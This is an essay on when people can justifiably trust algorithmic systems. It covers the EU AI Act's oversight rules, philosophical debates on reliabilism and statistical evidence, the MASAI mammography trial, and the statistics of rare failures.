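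Asking whether a system works is a practical strategy, because people who disagree about fairness may still agree that a fraud detector should detect fraud. The other questions still matter, because a perfectly accurate system can be unacceptable, and a debate about functionality alone might end once the developer had fixed the bugs. Nobody can judge whether a system works until someone has said what it is for. Robodebt, for example, worked if its purpose was only to send out debt notices.

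### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates how developers describe accuracy and how people supervise certain systems. Its strictest general duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in policing, employment and welfare benefits.

Article 15 requires these systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. In the instructions for use, developers must state the system's accuracy and the metrics they used to measure it. The Act doesn't prescribe a metric or set a minimum, since a reasonable figure for one task may be far too low for another. A developer could therefore declare 99 percent accuracy for a detector of rare cases even if most of its alarms are false. However, Article 13 also requires information about foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, about performance for particular groups.

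Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, a term the Act itself uses. For remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can exempt the police and border authorities from this requirement where it would be disproportionate.

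These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for welfare decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover (The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Even then, the Act would probably not cover a new Horizon or Robodebt. It applies to systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its preamble excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people. If a government replaced Robodebt's averaging with a learned model, the Act would apply. A government that kept the averaging would still have to comply with other laws, such as the EU's data protection rules on automated decisions.

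### Can human oversight make a bad system acceptable?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) criticises rules like Article 14. Green examined 41 policies that rely on people to supervise government algorithms and found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect, because they follow wrong advice and override good advice. The policies also give governments a reason to adopt flawed systems. An agency can answer any objection to an algorithm by saying that a person makes the final decision, and when something goes wrong, it can blame that person instead of the officials who bought the system.

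Experiments support the first part of this argument. Awareness of automation bias, which Article 14 calls for, helped only a little in Skitka's flight simulator. Requiring two people to confirm a match may not help much either, since her two-person crews did no better than people working alone, although Article 14 requires the two to confirm it separately. The second part is harder to test because nobody knows which systems governments would have rejected if they could not have promised oversight.

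Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works, rather than remove the people and keep the algorithm. The public or its representatives would review this case before the agency could go ahead. Amsterdam came close to the first step when it piloted its welfare model, and it dropped the model when the results were poor.

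Defenders of oversight can point to systems that lacked it, such as MiDAS, which accused tens of thousands of people in cases that no employee had read, and Robodebt, which began by removing the staff who used to call employers. People also catch some errors. When the Metropolitan Police's cameras wrongly flagged ten passers-by in a year, officers decided not to stop four of them. Someone contesting a decision also needs a person with the authority to change it, even if that person would not have noticed the mistake unprompted.

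In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue that oversight can work if the overseer has the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, enough self-control to act on it, and the right intentions. These conditions explain why a nominal human check so often fails. The Post Office's prosecutors could have dropped a case at any time, but they worked for an organisation that wanted to get its money back and have people believe its software. An investigator in Michigan might have fully intended to be fair, but if she had only a claimant's averaged wages, she could not have known that the claimant had told the truth.

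## Can a good track record ever be enough to justify trust?

A person who oversees a system needs evidence besides its output. Many learned models provide little, because nobody can follow the calculation from input to output. People can still count how often such a model has been right, and some philosophers argue that a good record can justify trust even if nobody can explain how the model achieved it.

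### Aspirin, lithium and opaque models

Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have given patients lithium to stabilise their mood for decades, and its workings are still uncertain. Defenders of opaque models in medicine build an argument on such cases:

1. Doctors are right to use a treatment that has done well in careful trials, even if nobody can explain why it works.
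2. An accurate model that nobody can explain is in the same position as such a treatment.
3. Choosing a less accurate model leads to missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests.
4. Where doctors know little about the causes of a disease, hospitals should therefore choose models by their tested performance and not give up accuracy for the sake of an explanation.

The history of medicine supports the first premise, because plausible explanations have often turned out to be wrong. Surgeons used to remove as much of the breast as possible because they believed this would stop cancer from returning. A series of trials proved the theory false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. More of them developed cancer and died than in the control group, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

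Defenders of the argument ask for much more than a high score. They want developers to test a model on data from varied places, compare it with current practice in trials that measure patients' health, and keep checking it afterwards. They also think hospitals should use it only for the tasks on which it has done well. The argument doesn't apply to every field. Structural engineers, for example, understand bridges well enough to explain why one will stand, and their explanations are good evidence that it will.

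The second premise is the weakest. A lithium tablet is the same in every hospital, and human bodies change slowly. But a model's inputs depend on scanners, record-keeping and doctors' habits, so its results in one hospital may not hold in the next. Critics add that doctors have to interpret a model's output and patients have to accept it, so a less accurate model that they understand might do more good. Researchers can test this prediction by comparing the two models' effects on patients' health in a trial.

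The pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk is a harder case for those who defend trust based on a track record. They reply that the model correctly predicted risk under existing care, and that the mistake would have been to use it to decide who needs care. But the researchers noticed the problem because they could read the rules of one of their models. A trial of the new admission policy would also have revealed it, but only after some patients had died. An explanation can sometimes expose a fault before it harms anyone, so that people don't have to wait for errors to appear in the track record.

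### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, make a more general argument about computer simulations, such as those of the climate or an epidemic, and think much of it applies to other uses of computers. They respond to a sceptic who says that we can justifiably believe a result only if we can check every step that led to it. No human could check every step of a large simulation, so the sceptic concludes that nobody is justified in believing its results.

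Their answer draws on reliabilism, a theory of justified belief that the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979:

1. A belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones.
2. A simulation can be reliable even if nobody can check all its steps.
3. A person can therefore be justified in believing its results without checking the steps.
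4. Anyone who claims that a particular simulation is reliable must give reasons for this.

Goldman's theory does not include the last requirement. On his view, someone who reads the temperature from a reliable thermometer has a justified belief even if she has no idea whether the thermometer is reliable. Durán and Formanek add the requirement because scientists do ask whether their methods are reliable, and Goldman's theory can't explain why they should. They describe four kinds of reasons for believing a method is reliable. The last column of the table covers how well each applies to a model that has learned its own rules from data.

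| Reason | What it involves | Difficulty with a learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Checking that the program solves its equations correctly, and comparing its results with measurements | Experts have not written down equations for the task, so the comparison with measurements has to do most of the work |
| Robustness analysis | Checking whether models with different structures give the same result | Models that learned from the same data may share the same errors |
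| History of successes and failures | Looking at how well the techniques behind the simulation have worked before | The history may be short or concern older versions |
| Expert knowledge | Asking experts about the assumptions and the plausible range of results | Experts can judge the outputs but often not the learned rules |

One of their examples of robustness analysis is a comparison of two simulations of an influenza epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, and the other represented local populations and the travel between them. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, although the second predicted that 5 to 10 percent more of the population would fall ill. Their agreement on timing is a reason to think the predicted peak did not result from a simplification in one of the models.

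On this theory, past success is only one of several reasons to trust a system. Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge rather weak on its own, because experts can be idiosyncratic. They consider verification and validation stronger; a system needs both. Robodebt would have passed verification, since it applied its averaging rule correctly, but validation against people's real fortnightly income would have exposed its errors.

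Anyone who gives reasons for trusting a simulation must also ask whether the methods that show it to be reliable are themselves reliable. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of checks ends. Someone who checks one thermometer against another faces the same problem, so it is hardly a special reason to distrust computers. The difficulties in the last column of the table are more serious for machine learning. In *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, Alvarado (2024) also questions whether the theory can justify trust in learned models.

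### Reliable at what?

A process is reliable only relative to some class of cases, and reliabilists have to say which class counts. Conee and Feldman (1998) show how hard this is in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*. In their example, Smith looks out of her window and sees a maple tree. She can accurately be described as forming her belief by sight, by recognising the shape of a leaf, and by identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, the window. Sight is fairly reliable in general and recognising maples by their leaves is more so, but people who try to identify trees behind solid objects usually fail.

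Conee and Feldman say that a solution must be a general rule, since anyone can pick a convenient class for each example. The rule must also give sensible verdicts without relying on a judgment that the person had good evidence. Everyday categories do not meet these conditions. For example, a quick glance is enough for Smith to know that there is a tree in the garden, but not how many leaves it has. Conee and Feldman call the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak".

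The same difficulty arises for anyone who uses an accuracy figure. In an invented example, a doctor wants to know how far to trust a program's reading of an X-ray of an 85-year-old woman, taken with a portable scanner. The program's test results include all of these figures:

| Test cases | Number | Correct | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 10,000 | 95% | 94.6 to 95.4% |
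| Patients X-rayed with a portable scanner | 400 | 80% | 76 to 84% |
| Women over 80 X-rayed with a portable scanner | 12 | 92% | 62 to 99.8% |

The patients in the bottom row are most like the woman, but there are too few of them to give a useful estimate. If the doctor narrowed the class until it contained only this patient, the program's accuracy would be either 0 or 100 percent, and the doctor would not know which. The doctor would do best to use the 80 percent figure, because the gap between 80 and 95 percent is far too large to be due to chance and the bottom row gives no reason to expect better accuracy.

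The philosopher Michael Bishop defends reliabilism by arguing that every theory of justification needs a solution to the generality problem. Conee (2013) disputes this in *The specificity of the generality problem*. Whichever of them is right, the doctor still has to choose a class.

Another reply is to count only cases that resemble the present one in both the input and the system's answer. This suits image classifiers, which can be accurate on ordinary photographs but unreliable on unusual ones. One classifier recognised motor scooters in their normal position but labelled a tilted one a parachute. Someone who shows it only ordinary photographs could still have good reason to believe its answers. However, she would need to know which differences affect those answers, and they may not be the ones that people notice. For example, a few pieces of tape on a stop sign made one program classify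 it as a speed limit sign.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) argues that the reference class problem is easier for a developer who makes predictions about many people at once. If two models disagree about a large group, the group's outcomes will show which model is further off, and the developer can correct it. This doesn't determine the right probability for any one person, but it lets the developer make a model's record good in every large class that anyone has thought to examine, and the doctor can't expect much more than that from statistics.

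### From a frequency to one person

People also hesitate to act against one person based on a frequency alone, even when they agree on which class the person belongs to. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen illustrated this in the 1970s with an example about gatecrashers. In the version that Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012) discuss in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, 1,000 people attend a stadium event, but only ten bought tickets. The organisers sue John, who was there, and have no other evidence against him. There is a 99 percent chance that he did not pay, but most people think a court should not find against him. They would accept a video of him climbing the fence, even if such videos were no more reliable than the statistic.

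Judith Jarvis Thomson's *Liability and Individualized Evidence* discusses a similar case, in which a taxi forces Mrs. Smith off the road and she sues the Red Cab Company. She knows only that the vehicle was a taxi and which companies have taxis in town. According to teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Thomson thinks that evidence about the individual offers some sort of "guarantee" that a correct verdict is not correct by luck.

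Enoch and colleagues explain the difference in terms of sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if, had it been false, the person would probably not have held it. (This is unrelated to the detection rate, which doctors also call sensitivity.) If John had paid, there would probably be no video of him climbing the fence, so a verdict based on the video is sensitive. The statistic would have been almost the same whether he paid or not.

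The same pattern appears outside the law. Someone who holds one of a million lottery tickets does not know that she has lost until she sees the result, however small her chance of winning. If she reads the winning numbers in a newspaper, she does know, even though newspapers sometimes print the wrong numbers. This is because the newspaper would probably have printed her number if she had won.

Philosophers disagree about whether this is the right explanation. Ross lists several others, including that a belief based on statistics is not "safe", which roughly means that it could easily have been false. In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, Enoch and Spectre (2019) defend their account against Michael Pardo, who thinks safety is what matters to the law.

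By the sensitivity test, algorithmic systems can provide either kind of evidence. A good face recognition system that matches a passer-by to a photograph of a wanted person would probably have given her a low score if she had been someone else. A risk score based only on age and past convictions is closer to the ticket statistic, because two people with the same age and record get the same score even if only one will reoffend. Michigan's averaged wages had this fault too, because a claimant who had honestly reported losing her job could have the same average as one who had hidden her earnings.

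It is less clear that courts should care whether evidence is sensitive. Enoch and colleagues ask readers to choose the legal system their children will live under: one that convicts only on sensitive evidence, or one that doesn't require it but convicts fewer innocent people. They think choosing the first would make a fetish of knowledge at the expense of innocent people. *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, a later paper by the same researchers, repeats that their explanation of people's intuitions does not by itself justify the legal distinction.

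They offer a practical justification instead, based on incentives. If courts convicted people on the ticket statistic, John would lose his case whether or not he had bought a ticket, so the law would give him no reason to buy one. The argument is weaker for crimes that would not happen without the offender. A man who decides not to commit a burglary does not need to worry about being convicted on statistics about burglars if there is no burglary to investigate.

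This gives a reason to treat diagnosis and accusation differently. A tumour does not respond to incentives, so a doctor can act on a well-measured frequency if the expected benefits outweigh the harm. An agency that accuses people of fraud because of the group they belong to gives honest members of that group no way to avoid the accusation. A better track record would mean fewer false accusations, but it would not remove this objection.

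### Would trust fall if the system got worse?

Warranted trust, in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, would fall if the system got worse. A track record can therefore support such trust only if a worse system would have had a worse record. A seller who runs ten tests and publishes only the best result will make almost any product look impressive. But if an independent laboratory chooses new test cases and publishes the results whatever they are, a bad system will probably do badly.

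Some philosophers think that trust requires an "extra factor" beyond reliability, and Durán reviews the debate over this claim. If that factor is something like goodwill, no track record could justify trusting a machine, though a good one could still justify relying on it. Reliance is what matters to a hospital deciding whether to use a program.

A model's explanations may not justify trust either. People often explain a decision sensibly after making it, but several explanations may fit the same decision, so the one they give may not be what led to it. A model's explanations can have the same fault. If a chatbot explains its wrong answers as convincingly as its right ones, its explanations are not evidence that an answer is right. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, the wrong answers came with short explanations, and people followed most of those answers.

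Even a true account of how a model works can mislead. One model that predicted whether patients would return to hospital gave a higher risk to those with a negative cocaine test in their records. A doctor who knows this may wrongly think it tells her how to keep patients out of hospital. An explanation is most useful when it can reveal a flaw in the model, as the heat map did when it highlighted text on the COVID-19 X-rays.

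### A trial with 100,000 women

Defenders of opaque models ask for trials that measure patients' health, and researchers in Sweden have run one for breast cancer screening. The trial, MASAI, randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI program gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. According to Lund University, the program also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

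Most tests of such programs count how often the output matches a label. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) mainly compared the number of interval cancers with the two methods. These are cancers that screening does not find and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. A cancer that both the program and the radiologists overlooked would count against them if it was diagnosed in that time.

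| | Screening with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Detection rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positive rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The trial aimed to show that screening with AI led to at most 20 percent more interval cancers than in the comparison group. The ratio between the two groups was 0.88, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The AI group met the target, but the result is compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more. An 18 percent increase would mean about three extra cases per 10,000 women.

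The trial's 12 percent difference could easily be chance, but news coverage made the result sound stronger. ecancer reported that AI reduces the rate of cancer diagnosis in the following years by 12 percent. A breast radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) also treated this reduction as an established improvement.

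The better detection rate is unlikely to be chance alone, but it is harder to interpret. The published rates imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI and 260 without it, a difference of nearly 80, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers with AI. Some of the additional cancers would probably have come to light after the two years, and finding those early may have helped. Others might never have harmed the woman, so treating them would have been unnecessary. The detection rate rose for invasive cancers but not for those that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue. This makes unnecessary treatment less of a worry, but a longer study would be needed to show how much of it there was.

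The trial did not measure whether AI saves lives. The radiologist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain adds that the trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists, and that it recorded no data on race or ethnicity. A clinic with inexperienced radiologists or a different AI system can't assume it would get the same results.

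The trial did show how the program and the radiologists performed together. Its results include any cancers the radiologists missed because the program had not marked them, as well as the cancers they found because of the program. The radiologists also had 44 percent less reading to do. A Swedish clinic with the same program and similar staff therefore has good reason to use it, even if nobody there can explain how it works.

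### Failures too rare to see

The MASAI researchers could compare interval cancers because there were about 175 of them. Some failures are so rare that a test will probably not include any. The limit for small groups of people applies here too: after *n* independent trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. (The 3 is there because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.)

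After 1,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent. At that rate, a system would fail 3,000 times in a million uses. This may be acceptable for a program that sorts photographs, but not for one that controls a radiotherapy machine. To show that the failure rate is below one in a million, a developer would need three million tests without a failure. If one test failed, the developer would need about 4.7 million tests in total.

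The formula sets too low a limit on the failure rate for most real tests, because it assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble the cases in use and that the system stays the same. If 1,000 tests consist of ten slight variations on each of 100 situations, they may provide little more evidence than 100 tests, which would raise the limit to 3 percent. After a software update, the old tests count only if there is reason to think that the update did not affect the relevant failures. The limit also does not hold when an attacker searches for the one input in a million that makes the system fail.

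Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in 2016. Crashes in the United States killed about 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars were at least as safe as human drivers, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

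Many good cars would fail this test. Cars exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 5 percent chance of driving that far without a death, and cars twice as safe would have a 22 percent chance. A company could instead measure injuries, which are much more common than deaths and so require fewer miles of driving. This assumes that cars that cause fewer injuries also cause fewer deaths, but a car could be good at avoiding minor collisions and still fail in the rare situations that kill people.

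Safety engineers therefore also look for evidence in the design. Suppose they are 90 percent sure that a system is free of a certain fault, which would make it fail once in 10,000 uses. Even a faulty system would have a 90 percent chance of passing 1,000 tests, so after 1,000 clean tests they should be only 90.9 percent sure. If they instead inspect the design with a method that would find the fault nine times out of ten, and it finds nothing, they should be 98.9 percent sure. The inspection is much stronger evidence than the 1,000 tests because a faulty system would probably have failed it.

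Evidence of this kind makes it reasonable for people to drive across a new bridge that has no track record. Engineers know how its materials behave and can calculate the loads it will bear. These calculations are only as good as the theory behind them, as the surgeons' theory of breast cancer shows, so engineers also test materials and models. For a learned model, engineers usually have no comparable theory to predict how it will behave in a situation nobody has tested.

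A company can still design safeguards around the model. If two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 uses and their failures are independent, both will fail together only once in a million uses. The company can measure each failure rate with a few thousand tests, although it needs separate evidence of independence. It can also limit the damage from errors. No realistic number of tests will show that a customer service agent never sends a wrong refund, but the company can require a person to approve any refund above $100. It can enforce that rule with a few lines of ordinary code, which an engineer can read and check.
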